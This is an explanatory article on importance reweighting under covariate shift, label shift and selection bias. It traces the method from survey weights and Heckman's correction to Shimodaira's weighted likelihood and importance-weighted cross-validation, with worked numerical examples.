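# Importance reweighting for covariate shift and label shift, and its limits under selection bias

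## Training on one population, predicting for another

Importance reweighting is a statistical method for building or testing a predictive model with labelled data from one population when the model will be used on another. The first population is called the source distribution, written p, and the second is called the target distribution, written q. The method weights each training example by its probability under q divided by its probability under p. Examples that are rarer in the source than in the target therefore count for more, and those that are more common in the source count for less.

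The population a model is trained on often differs from the one it is used on. A bank that wants to predict which loan applicants will repay has repayment records only for the applicants it approved. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) mentions models that predict where an animal species lives, which have more data from regions where data is easier to gather. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) points to diagnostic tools that developers fit to mostly white patients and hospitals then use on more diverse ones.

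### Risk and the weighting identity

A predictive model h takes an input x, such as a patient's age and test results, and returns a prediction h(x) of a label y, such as whether the patient has a disease. A loss function ℓ(h(x), y) measures how far the prediction is from y. The simplest loss for a classifier is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A model's risk is its expected loss over a distribution, so with this loss the risk is the error rate.

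Nobody can compute the risk directly because the distribution is unknown, so learning algorithms minimize the average loss on the training examples. This principle is called empirical risk minimization, and Vapnik notes in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* that least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of it. His formulation assumes that a single fixed, unknown distribution both produces the training data and defines the risk. If the training data come from p but the model will be applied to data from q, the average training loss approaches the risk under p, and more data from p will not bring it closer to the risk under q.

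The remedy is a short piece of algebra. Write the target risk as a sum over all possible pairs (x, y), or an integral if they are continuous, then multiply and divide by p(x, y):

R_q(h) = Σ q(x, y) · ℓ(h(x), y)

= Σ p(x, y) · [q(x, y) / p(x, y)] · ℓ(h(x), y)

= E_p[ w(x, y) · ℓ(h(x), y) ], where w(x, y) = q(x, y) / p(x, y).

The target risk is thus the source expectation of the loss multiplied by the ratio w, which is called the importance weight or density ratio. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) traces the idea to importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution using draws from another. For a fixed model, the weighted average loss on source data is an unbiased estimate of the target risk. Importance-weighted risk minimization chooses the model that minimizes this weighted average.

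The algebra requires overlap, meaning that every example that is possible under the target must have positive probability under the source. Where q is positive and p is zero, the second line divides by zero. The reverse case is harmless, since an example that never occurs in the target gets weight zero. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was harder to get than blood from sick patients, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. Reweighting could not have fixed this data set, because it contained none of the healthy older men whom the test would have to recognize.

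Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of young patients and 20% of old ones. The source population is 80% young and 20% old, the target population is half and half, and the two are alike within each age group. Among 1,000 source patients, the classifier makes 40 errors on the 800 young and 40 on the 200 old, an error rate of 8%. Reweighting gives each young patient a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each old patient a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 40 errors on the young then count as 25 and the 40 on the old as 100. The weighted error rate is 125/1,000 = 12.5%, which equals the true target error rate, half of 5% plus half of 20%.

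Weights can also change which model training selects. Suppose a second classifier errs on 7% of the young and 13% of the old. Its source error is 8.2%, so unweighted training selects the first classifier, but its target error is 10%, so weighted training selects the second. The choice changes only because each classifier is better in one of the groups. If one classifier were better in both, training would select it under any weights.

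### Covariate shift and label shift

The weight q(x, y)/p(x, y) is of little use as it stands. To estimate it, one would need labelled examples from the target, and anyone who had enough of those could simply train on them. The usual situation is that labels exist only for the source, while the target supplies inputs without labels. To get a usable weight from such data one has to assume that the two populations have something in common, and a joint distribution factors in two ways that each suggest what it might be:

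p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y).

Covariate shift is the assumption that the distribution of inputs (called covariates in statistics) changes but the distribution of y given x does not. The factor p(y|x) then cancels from the ratio, and the weight becomes w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Under label shift, also called target shift, the distribution of labels changes but the distribution of x given y does not. The factor p(x|y) then cancels, and the weight becomes w(y) = q(y)/p(y), one number per class.

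Both corrections use labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Under covariate shift, the target inputs are direct evidence about q(x), but under label shift the quantity of interest is q(y), which has to be inferred from those inputs because the target labels are unobserved. Label shift has a weaker overlap condition, though. As Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) explain in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, the training data need only contain examples of every class that occurs in the target.

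Which assumption is more plausible often depends on the direction of causation. Covariate shift is natural when x causes y. Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, gives the example of predicting lung cancer in five years' time from present smoking habits. A public smoking ban may change how many people smoke, but it does not change the risk for a person with given habits. Label shift is natural when y causes x, as diseases cause symptoms. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on data from August, 0.1% of which are pneumonia cases. By January, an outbreak has made pneumonia much more common, but it still looks the same on an X-ray.

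The two assumptions lead to very different answers here. Suppose the only input is whether the patient coughs, and that 90% of patients with pneumonia cough, compared with 10% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia is about 0.9% when 0.1% of patients have it, but about 32% when 5% do. An analyst who assumed covariate shift would see more coughing in January, give the coughers in the August data more weight, and leave the estimate for each of them at 0.9%.

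Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates this with a classifier of cats and dogs. Suppose the images stay the same but the labels swap, so that everything once called a cat is now a dog and vice versa. The unlabelled target data are then the same as if nothing had changed, so no algorithm can tell the two situations apart, and a classifier that is right in one is wrong in the other.

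Covariate shift alone does not guarantee success either. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) considered learners that have a labelled source sample and an unlabelled target sample. They proved that a guarantee also requires the two input distributions to be similar and some classifier in the model class to do well on both populations. If either condition is missing, covariate shift and the other condition are not enough. They also found pairs of tasks that the learner cannot distinguish, where reweighting helps greatly in one and does severe harm in the other. These results are consistent with the weighting identity, because the identity concerns exact weights and expectations, while a learner has finite samples and usually has to estimate the weights from them.

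### Selection into the data

So far p and q have been any two distributions. Very often, though, the source is a part of the target: some members of the population entered the data and others did not. A selection variable s records this, with s = 1 for an example that entered the training data and s = 0 for one that did not. The target distribution q(x, y) is then the whole population, the source distribution p(x, y) is the population given s = 1, and Bayes' rule connects them:

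p(x, y) = q(x, y) · P(s=1|x, y) / P(s=1), so w(x, y) = P(s=1) / P(s=1|x, y).

If selection depends only on the inputs, the weight simplifies to P(s=1)/P(s=1|x), which Zadrozny proved correct for any classifier and any loss function. Overlap now means that P(s=1|x) is above zero for every x in the population. In the age example, suppose the population is half young and half old, and recruiters reach 80% of the young and 20% of the old. The overall selection probability is 0.5, so the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the young and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the old, the same as before. Estimating P(s=1|x) requires inputs for both selected and unselected people, but no labels for the unselected.

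The weights depend on whether the target is the whole population or only the part that the data missed. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (Shannon, Liu and Reluga, 2026) treats filling in missing entries as a covariate shift problem whose target is the missing part, so the weight is proportional to P(s=0|x)/P(s=1|x). The people the recruiters missed are 20% young and 80% old, which gives weights of 0.25 for the young and 4 for the old. The classifier's error among the people they missed is 17%.

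Zadrozny distinguishes four ways in which s can depend on x and y. Statisticians had already named most of them in work on missing data, using vocabulary that goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976).

| What selection depends on | Statisticians' name | Kind of shift | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither x nor y | Missing completely at random | None | 1 |
| x only | Missing at random | Covariate shift | P(s=1) / P(s=1 given x) |
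| y only | Missing not at random ("self-masked") | Label shift | P(s=1) / P(s=1 given y) |
| x and y together, or unrecorded causes of y | Missing not at random | Neither | P(s=1) / P(s=1 given x and y), which the data do not reveal |

The names are easy to misread, since data can be "missing at random" even when something other than chance affects which values are lost. Van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the three terms with a weighing scale. If its batteries run out, the lost readings are missing completely at random. If it fails more often on soft surfaces, and someone has recorded the surface each time, they are missing at random. If it fails more often under heavy objects, they are missing not at random, because the chance of losing a reading depends on the lost value itself.

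Selection that depends only on recorded variables is also called selection on observables. Zadrozny considers it the most important case in practice and concludes that x must include everything that affected selection, even variables unrelated to the outcome. If doctors decided who got a treatment partly based on some detail in the patients' files, x must include that detail.

Selection on x alone (missing at random) always produces covariate shift, but not every covariate shift can arise from selection. A selection probability cannot exceed 1, so selection from q can produce p only if p(x)/q(x) stays below some fixed bound. Hein's chapter in the collection of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues gives the counterexample of two bell curves with the same spread and different centres. Their ratio grows without limit in one tail, so neither curve can be a selected sample of the other, though the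 two may well be related by covariate shift. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025), a study of Japanese labour data, nevertheless treats covariate shift and missing at random as equivalent, as many authors do.

Selection that depends only on the label fits label shift, because the selected examples in each class are still a random sample of that class. *Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?* (Sportisse, Schmutz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of doctors who prefer to label the scans of sick patients first. The paper's method weights each labelled example by 1/P(s=1|y), so an example from a class with a one-in-three chance of being labelled counts three times. The weight omits the factor P(s=1), which is constant and doesn't affect which model minimizes the weighted loss.

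In the fourth case, also known as selection on unobservables, a correct weight exists, but computing it requires knowing how selection varied with y among people with the same x, and y is unknown for everyone who was left out. Weights based only on x do not remove this bias. Zadrozny sees no hope of learning from the selected sample unless another variable accounts for the selection and is recorded for everyone, selected or not. Econometricians usually assume they are in this fourth case, and the economist James Heckman devised a different kind of correction for it.

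Selection and a change of population can occur together. For example, hospital B may want to use a tool from hospital A, where diagnoses are known only for the patients whom doctors chose to test. Ulichney and Coston show that under selection on observables, covariate shift and overlap, the two corrections multiply. The factor q(x)/p(x) adjusts from all of hospital A's patients to hospital B's, and 1/P(s=1|x) corrects for the patients hospital A never tested. They add that overlap can be partly checked, but selection on observables and covariate shift cannot be tested directly from the data. For example, a bank whose approved applicants repaid 95% of the time cannot tell from its own records whether refused applicants with the same details on file would have repaid at that rate or only 60% of the time.

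## Survey weights and Heckman's correction, 1952 to 1979

By the end of the 1970s, well before machine learning researchers took up the problem, statisticians and econometricians had two ways to handle unrepresentative samples. Survey statisticians weighted each observation by the inverse of its probability of entering the sample. Econometricians often worked with samples that people had selected themselves into, for example by taking a job, and some modelled the selection instead.

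### Weighting by inverse selection probability

If large firms employ most of the workforce, a statistics office that surveys businesses may contact half of the large firms but only one small firm in thirty. In 1952 Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson derived an estimator for samples drawn with such unequal probabilities. It weights each unit in inverse proportion to its probability of inclusion, as de Waal and Scholtus (2023) explain in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*.

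Let y_k be the value for member k of the population, such as a firm's number of employees, and let π_k be the probability that the sampling plan selects that member. The selection variable for that member is s_k. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator of the population total is

Ŷ = Σ s_k · y_k / π_k,

where the sum runs over the whole population but only sampled members contribute to it. The values y_k are fixed numbers, and the only random quantity is s_k, whose expectation is π_k. Therefore

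E[Ŷ] = Σ π_k · y_k / π_k = Σ y_k,

which is the true total. The proof assumes nothing about the values y_k or what they depend on. It requires only that the statistician knows every π_k and that none of them is zero, which is the overlap condition again.

Suppose a population has 900 small firms with 5 employees each and 100 large firms with 200 each, a total of 24,500 employees. A sample contains 30 of the small firms, with 150 employees in all, and 50 of the large ones, with 10,000. Weighting the small firms by 900/30 = 30 and the large firms by 100/50 = 2 gives an estimate of 30 × 150 + 2 × 10,000 = 24,500 employees, which is correct. Without weights, the average sampled firm has about 127 employees, which would imply nearly 127,000 in the population, about five times the true total.

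When selection depends on x, the weight 1/π_k is the importance weight P(s=1)/P(s=1|x) without its constant numerator. A survey office sets the selection probabilities, but nonresponse changes them, and de Waal and Scholtus note that response rates have fallen steadily for 50 years. Opt-in online surveys and "Big Data" have no known sampling plan. Wooldridge, in *Inverse probability weighted M-estimators for sample selection, attrition, and stratification*, observes that outside stratified sampling the analyst must usually estimate the probabilities first. The guarantee then also depends on the selection model.

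### Samples drawn by outcome

Investigators sometimes select on the outcome deliberately. Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, studied how to estimate a model of people's choices from data collected this way. Their motivating case was commuting. They point out that interviewing transit users at the station and drivers at the parking lot is often cheaper than visiting commuters at home. The share of drivers in such a sample depends on how many interviewers stood in the parking lot, so a model fitted to it without correction will generally misestimate how likely people are to drive.

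Their remedy was to weight each person's contribution to the log-likelihood by the population share of the chosen alternative divided by its sample share. In the notation used here, the estimator maximizes

Σ w(y_i) · log P(y_i | x_i; θ), where w(y) = q(y) / p(y)

and θ stands for the model's parameters. This is the label-shift weight, applied more than two decades before machine learning researchers took up the same problem. The difference is in the information available. As Imbens (1992) remarks in *An Efficient Method of Moments Estimator for Discrete Choice Models*, early studies such as Manski and Lerman's dealt only with the case where the population shares are known exactly, whereas later label-shift methods infer them from unlabelled inputs. The sample cannot supply the shares by itself. The software package choicer includes a well-known data set on intercity travel that over-represents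 the less common modes of transport, and its guide, *Choice-based sampling and WESML weights*, explains that the data come without weights because the population shares are not part of them.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, applied the method to war. Their data had 303,814 observations, each a pair of countries in one year since the Second World War, and only 1,042 of these pairs were at war. A researcher who wants to add an expensive new variable could collect it only for the 1,042 wars and an equal number of randomly chosen peaceful pairs. Each war would then get a weight of 0.0034/0.5, or about 0.007, and each peaceful pair a weight of 0.9966/0.5, or about 1.99, so a peaceful pair would count about 291 times as much as a war.

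Logistic regression can be corrected without weights. Sampling by outcome multiplies the odds of war by the same factor, here 291, for every pair of countries. Logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds, so the sampling adds a constant, ln 291 ≈ 5.67, to the intercept and does not change the other coefficients. The researcher can fit the model to the balanced sample and subtract 5.67 from the intercept. This correction lowers a predicted 50% chance of war to about 0.34%.

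Correcting the intercept gives somewhat more precise estimates than weighting if the model is correct, but weighting can do better in large samples if the model has the wrong form. King and Zeng prefer weighting in most cases where the population share is known, because social scientists' models often have the wrong form. They add that the usual standard errors are badly wrong for the weighted estimator, so analysts need a corrected formula.

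Both corrections assume that the people sampled within each outcome are typical of everyone with that outcome. King and Zeng give an example that violates this assumption, a study that compares liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who do not have the disease. The patients had to seek care, find the right specialist and take the right tests. Anything that made them more likely to do so will look like a cause of cancer, and weighting by the frequency of the disease does not remove this bias.

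### Heckman's two equations

Nobody designs the sample of wages that labour economists observe. They may want to know what wage a woman with a given education could earn, but they observe wages only for women who work, and whether a woman works depends partly on the wage she could get. *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977), a working paper published in a journal in 1979, describes the accepted practice of the time as ignoring the problem in the estimates and mentioning it in the text. The paper also notes that analysts can cause the same bias themselves, for instance by keeping only stable marriages in a study of married women's work.

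The model has one equation for the outcome and one for selection:

y = f(x) + ε

s = 1 if g(z) + u > 0, and s = 0 otherwise.

In the wage example, y is the logarithm of the wage and f(x) is its average among all women with characteristics x, whether or not they work. The variables z, which normally include x, affect whether a woman works. Heckman assumes that f and g are linear. The error ε stands for everything else that affects the wage, and u for everything else that affects the decision to work. The errors are jointly normal, and their distribution does not depend on x or z. Both have mean zero, ε has standard deviation σ, u has standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. Selection therefore follows a probit model, in which the probability of selection is Φ(g(z)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

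If ρ is positive, the unrecorded traits that raise a woman's wage also make her more likely to work, so working women earn more on average than f(x). The size of the difference follows in two steps. Joint normality makes it possible to write ε = ρσu + v, where v is independent of u and has mean zero. Selection tells us only that u > −g(z), so

E[ε | s=1] = ρσ · E[u | u > −g(z)].

The average of a standard normal variable above a cutoff −g is the integral of u·φ(u) from −g upwards, divided by the probability Φ(g) of being above the cutoff. Here φ is the normal density. Since the derivative of −φ(u) is u·φ(u), the integral equals φ(g). The result is

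E[y | x, z, s=1] = f(x) + ρσ · λ(g(z)), where λ(g) = φ(g) / Φ(g).

The function λ is called the inverse Mills ratio. It is close to zero when selection is nearly certain and grows without limit as selection becomes rarer.

If ρ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, then ρσ = 0.45. In a group of women where half work, g = 0 and λ = 0.399/0.5 ≈ 0.80, so the bias is about 0.36. In a group where only 5% work, g ≈ −1.645 and λ ≈ 2.06, so the bias is about 0.93. These biases are in log wages, so the typical wage looks about 43% too high in the first group and about two and a half times its true value in the second.

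Because the bias varies with the selection rate, it also distorts comparisons between groups. If 95% of graduates and 50% of other women work, the biases are 0.05 and 0.36, and a regression on working women understates the graduates' advantage by 0.31. A variable that affects only the decision to work can also appear to affect wages. In Heckman's example, that variable is children, so lower pay among working mothers need not mean that employers discriminate against them.

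If ρ = 0, the extra term is zero. Ordinary regression on the selected sample then estimates f without bias, no matter how uneven the selection is, as long as f is specified correctly.

### The two-step estimator

The formula turns selection bias into a familiar regression problem, a missing explanatory variable. That variable, λ, can be estimated.

1. Fit the probit model for s to everyone, selected or not, and use it to compute λ for each selected person.
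2. Among the selected, regress y on x and the estimated λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the remaining coefficients estimate f.

A prediction for a random member of the population uses the estimate of f without the λ term. If the coefficient on λ is not zero, the usual standard errors are wrong, partly because λ is an estimate, and Heckman derived a replacement. Fitting both equations together by maximum likelihood makes better use of the data but was harder to compute in the 1970s. Heckman recommended the two-step estimates as a starting point for the maximum likelihood fit.

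The first step requires z for the people who were left out of the sample. Heckman calls a sample censored if the data allow an estimate of the selection probability, and truncated if they do not. A bank that keeps the applications it refused has a censored sample. If it deletes them, the sample is truncated and the bank cannot fit the probit without outside information.

Heckman tried the method on 1,735 married white American women aged 30 to 44, of whom 812 had worked in 1966. In the probit, each child under six lowered g by about 0.5, enough to reduce a 50% chance of working to 31%. The correction hardly changed the wage equation, and Heckman judged the uncorrected version the best. But he found strong evidence of selection bias in the equation for hours worked. Its corrected estimates implied that a 1% rise in wages increases hours by 4.5%, which he called unduly large.

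### The exclusion restriction

The second step has to separate f(x) from ρσλ. This is much easier if z contains at least one variable, not in x, that affects selection but has no direct effect on the outcome. Economists call this requirement the exclusion restriction. Heckman's wage equation formally met it by leaving out young children, family assets and the husband's wage, all of which were in the probit.

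Suppose two groups of women have the same education and experience, but only the second group has young children. If 50% of the first group and 31% of the second work, the values of λ are 0.798 and 1.141, a difference of 0.343. If children have no effect on the wage a woman could earn, f(x) is the same for both groups, and any difference in their average observed wages must come from selection. If working mothers' log wages are 0.154 higher on average, then ρσ = 0.154/0.343 ≈ 0.45. But if motherhood lowers the wages employers offer, this calculation attributes the wrong amount to selection, and we cannot detect the error from working women's wages alone.

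Without such a variable, f and λ are both functions of x, and the data show only their combined effect. The regression can separate them only by assuming that f is a straight line and that the errors are normal, which gives λ a particular curve. That curve is slight between selection probabilities of 31% and 69%, where λ falls by 0.63 but stays within 0.03 of a straight line. Over that range, λ is nearly a linear function of the other explanatory variables. This collinearity means that small chance variations in the data can change the estimates a lot. If the errors are not normal, λ has a different curve, and the regression may attribute a bend in f to selection, or the reverse. Heckman's hours equation was vulnerable to these problems because it used the same variables as the probit.

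Later critics focused on this weakness. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, reviewed simulation studies of the estimator and advised checking for collinearity before choosing a method. Without collinearity, maximum likelihood did best and the two-step method gave reasonable results. With collinearity, the most robust of the simple methods was ordinary regression on the selected sample, which Heckman had set out to correct. Its estimates are biased, but they can be closer to the truth than unbiased estimates that vary much more from sample to sample. Christopher Winship and Robert Mare had already warned in a 1992 review that the two-step results may be sensitive to the assumptions about selection, and urged researchers to report several methods side by side.

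Researchers also often misused the method. *Is the Magic Still There*, a review of its use in criminology, found that some miscalculated λ or the standard errors, and others applied the two-step method to yes-or-no outcomes. The last mistake matters for classifiers, because the derivation above assumes a continuous outcome with a normal error.

Despite these difficulties, Heckman's method can correct for selection on unobservables, which weights based on recorded variables do not. Suppose again that ρσ = 0.45 and that every woman has a 50% chance of working given her recorded characteristics. Each weight 1/P(s=1|z) then equals 2, so the weighted average equals the unweighted one and the bias of 0.36 remains. Manski and Lerman could weight by outcome because outside statistics gave the share of commuters who drive, but no statistics record the wages that women without jobs would have earned.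 Weighting therefore needs selection probabilities that are known or can be estimated, but it assumes nothing about how the outcome is distributed. Heckman's method assumes a joint distribution for two unobserved errors.

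## Shimodaira's weighted likelihood, 2000

Survey weights correct for how people entered a sample. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira asked more generally how much each observation should count when a researcher fits a model of y given x and the source and target differ only by covariate shift. Machine learning researchers usually cite this paper for the term "covariate shift".

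Shimodaira showed that the best weight in large samples is the importance weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x) if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between x and y. If the model is correctly specified, the best weight is 1 for every observation.

### What maximum likelihood converges to

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters θ that maximize the average of log P(y_i | x_i; θ) over the training data. As the sample grows, this average approaches its expectation under p, which splits into two parts:

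E_p[log P(y|x; θ)] = C − E_p[D(x; θ)], where D(x; θ) = Σ p(y|x) · log [p(y|x) / P(y|x; θ)].

The sum in D runs over the possible values of y, and the constant C does not depend on θ. D(x; θ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of y at the input x is from the true one. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The maximum likelihood estimate therefore tends to the parameters that minimise the average divergence over the source inputs. A misspecified model has to be wrong somewhere, and this average gives more weight to accuracy where source examples are common, even if hardly any target examples fall there.

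Shimodaira's estimator instead maximizes

Σ w(x_i) · log P(y_i | x_i; θ).

The weighting identity implies that the weighted estimator converges to the parameters with the smallest divergence averaged over the target inputs, which is the best the model can do for the target. Manski and Lerman's estimator for samples of commuters has the same form, with a weight that depends on y instead of x. Survey statisticians already used such an estimator, which they called pseudo-maximum likelihood. Shimodaira added a comparison of possible weights and a way to choose among them when the sample is not large.

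### A straight line fitted to a cubic

Shimodaira's best-known example is a regression in which the true relation is a cubic and the model is a straight line:

y = −x + x³ + noise.

The source inputs are normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the target inputs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. With normal noise of constant variance, maximum likelihood is the same as least squares.

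Both limiting lines follow from the moments of the normal distribution. If the inputs have mean μ and variance τ², the slope of the least-squares line equals the average slope of the curve:

slope = E[−1 + 3x²] = −1 + 3(μ² + τ²).

The line also passes through the point (μ, −μ + μ³ + 3μτ²), whose coordinates are the average x and the average y.

For the source, μ = 0.5 and τ² = 0.25. The slope is −1 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the average y is −0.5 + 0.125 + 0.375 = 0. The line passes through (0.5, 0), so it is −0.25 + 0.5x. For the target, μ = 0 and τ² = 0.09, so the slope is −1 + 0.27 = −0.73 and the line is −0.73x. The slopes have opposite signs because the cubic falls between about −0.58 and 0.58 and rises outside that interval. About 95% of target inputs lie in the falling part, but about 44% of source inputs lie to the right of it, where the curve rises steeply.

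Over the target inputs, the mean squared distance from the true curve is 0.203 for the unweighted line and 0.0044 for the best target line, about 46 times smaller. Over the source inputs, the unweighted line has the lower error, 0.375 compared with 0.886, so a researcher who compared the two on source data would choose the unweighted line even though it fits the target worse.

The weights in this example are moderate, with none above 3.64. An observation at x = 0 has weight 2.75, one at x = 0.5 has weight 0.42, and one at x = 1 has weight 0.011, so the steep part of the curve has almost no effect on the weighted fit.

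The best line for the target fits well here only because the cubic is nearly straight where the target inputs lie. In *Introduction and Problem Formulation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on covariate shift, Sugiyama and Kawanabe warn that a straight line fitted to a function that fluctuates strongly predicts nothing useful. Weighting cannot fix this, so the chapter concentrates on models that are approximately correct.

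### Why a correct model needs no weights

If the model is correctly specified, some parameter value θ₀ makes the divergence D(x; θ₀) zero at every x. Its average is then zero over any distribution of inputs, source or target, and no parameter value can do better. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3* of a short course on transfer learning, use this argument to show that ordinary maximum likelihood adapts to covariate shift "for free". The weighted and unweighted estimates both approach θ₀ and differ only in how much they vary from sample to sample.

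If the true relation in the example were a straight line with noise of variance σ², the noise would add about 2.36σ²/n to the expected squared error on the target for the unweighted fit, and about 4.18σ²/n for the weighted fit. The weighted fit would therefore need 77% more observations for the same accuracy. Its variance depends on the square of the weights, so the heavily weighted observations add more noise than the lightly weighted ones remove.

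The figure 2.36 is a case of a general formula. Ge, Tang and colleagues, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023), proved under certain conditions that the extra target loss of the unweighted estimate is at most of the order of

Tr(I_q · I_p⁻¹) / n,

where I_p and I_q are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much an average observation from the source or the target reveals about the parameters. Without a shift, the two matrices are equal and the trace is the number of parameters, here 2 for the intercept and the slope. Shimodaira's shift raises it only to 2.36. The trace can become large if the source inputs reveal little about some parameter. If they had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.5, they would say little about the slope, and the trace would be 137.

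A shift can also make the estimate more accurate. If the source inputs were normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the trace would be 1.09, lower than with no shift, because widely spaced inputs determine a slope more precisely. Researchers can exploit this in active learning, where they choose which inputs to label and so create covariate shift on purpose. Kanamori and Shimodaira study active learning in their chapter of the collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. They fit the model by weighted likelihood so that the estimate converges to the best model for the target even if the model is misspecified.

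### Raising the weight to a power

Most models used in practice are neither exactly right nor fitted to unlimited data. Shimodaira's compromise was to raise each weight to a power α between 0 and 1, and so maximize Σ w(x_i)^α · log P(y_i | x_i; θ). A power of 0 gives ordinary maximum likelihood and a power of 1 gives full weighting. With α = 0.5, a weight of 100 becomes 10 and a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.1. Kimura and Hino (2023), in *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation*, point out that

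p(x) · w(x)^α = p(x)^(1−α) · q(x)^α,

so the flattened weights fit the model to a blend of the two input distributions. In the cubic example with α = 0.5, the blend is a normal distribution with mean 0.13 and standard deviation 0.36, and the fitted line tends to −0.005 − 0.55x.

The table gives approximate mean squared distances from the true curve over the target inputs, calculated for noise with a standard deviation of 1.

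| Power α | Limiting line | Error at n = 100 | Error at n = 1,000 | Error with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 + 0.50x | 0.244 | 0.207 | 0.203 |
| 0.5 | −0.005 − 0.55x | 0.039 | 0.0105 | 0.0073 |
| 1 | −0.73x | 0.046 | 0.0086 | 0.0044 |

Raising the weights to the power of one half removes more than 98% of the avoidable error and adds less variance than full weighting does. It fits better than full weighting up to about 340 observations. Beyond that, the remaining bias matters more than the variance it saves. The turning point depends on the noise, the shift and the shape of the true curve. *Stratified Learning* (2021) notes that the variance may also rise sharply as the number of input variables grows.

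Kimura and Hino's experiments show that full weighting can do harm even when the weights are known exactly. They split five standard data sets into source and target parts by a known rule and trained the same kind of classifier with different weights. Full weighting lowered the error rate on three data sets, in one case from 33% to 22%, but raised it from 38% to 41% on a breast cancer set and from 33% to 37% on a diabetes set. Raising the weights to the best power for each set gave a slightly lower error than either no weighting or full weighting on all five. This comparison favors flattening, because they chose the best power by looking at the target labels. The shift was also far more severe than most real ones. A move of one standard deviation along a random direction changed the odds of landing in the source part by a factor of about nine million. They ran only ten trials per data set,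 and the results varied widely between trials.

### A criterion for choosing the power

Choosing α without target labels requires estimating the target loss from the source data, and Shimodaira derived a criterion for doing this. Let ℓ_i(θ) = −log P(y_i | x_i; θ) be the loss on observation i, and let θ̂ be the estimate for a given α. The derivation has four main steps.

1. For a fixed θ, the average of w(x_i) · ℓ_i(θ) is an unbiased estimate of the target loss. The full weight appears here whatever the value of α, because the target stays the same.
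2. At θ̂ this average is usually too low, because the same observations determined θ̂.
3. In a large sample, θ̂ differs from its limit by about −H⁻¹ times the average of w(x_i)^α · ∇ℓ_i. Here ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss, and H is the expected matrix of second derivatives of w^α · ℓ. Each observation thus pulls the estimate in the direction that lowers its own loss.
4. The expected product of this pull and the weighted gradient gives the size of the underestimate, Tr(J · H⁻¹)/n, where J = E_p[w^(1+α) · ∇ℓ · ∇ℓᵀ].

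Adding the correction and multiplying by 2n gives the criterion:

IC(α) = 2 Σ w(x_i) · ℓ_i(θ̂) + 2 Tr(J · H⁻¹).

The researcher replaces J and H with sample averages, computes IC for several values of α and keeps the α with the smallest IC. IC/(2n) has the same expectation as the target loss, up to terms that shrink faster than 1/n.

If there is no shift and the model is correct, J equals H, the trace equals the number of parameters, and the formula reduces to the Akaike information criterion, a standard model-selection tool that penalizes each model for its number of parameters. If the true relation in the example were a straight line, the trace would be 2.36 at α = 0 and 4.18 at α = 1, so full weighting would have to fit the weighted data noticeably better to be selected.

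Shimodaira distributed short programs for the least-squares case. According to the *LSIC HOME PAGE*, version 0.1 dates from December 1997, almost three years before the paper appeared. *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference* (2021) develops a Bayesian criterion for the same choice. The derivation of Shimodaira's criterion requires a differentiable loss, which excludes a classifier's error rate, and assumes that the model has few parameters compared with the sample size.

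### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Cross-validation avoids both limitations. It divides the training data into parts and, for each part, fits the model to the others and measures the loss on that part. Analysts use it to choose many kinds of settings and could use it to choose α.

Ordinary cross-validation fails here because the held-out observations also come from the source, so their average loss estimates the source risk no matter how the model was trained. In the cubic example, cross-validation would choose the unweighted line over the best target line.

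Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed multiplying the loss on each left-out observation by w(x). They proved that when one observation is left out at a time, the average of these weighted losses is an unbiased estimate of the target risk of a model trained on n − 1 observations. The model fitted to the other n − 1 observations does not depend on the one left out, so it can be treated as fixed for that observation and the weighting identity applies. The proof assumes that the weights are known and finite. It does not depend on the form of the loss, the model or the training method, so it covers error rates and models with no fixed number of parameters.

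Their first experiment fitted a straight line to a curve, sin(πx)/(πx), from 150 observations. The source inputs had mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the target inputs had mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25, so most of the target lay where source data were sparse. Each method chose among eleven powers from 0 to 1, and the researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The mean target error was 0.356 when ordinary cross-validation chose the power and 0.077 when the weighted version did. The weighted version came close to the best possible choice, made with knowledge of the target error, which gave 0.069. Noise that no model could predict accounts for 0.0625 of each figure.

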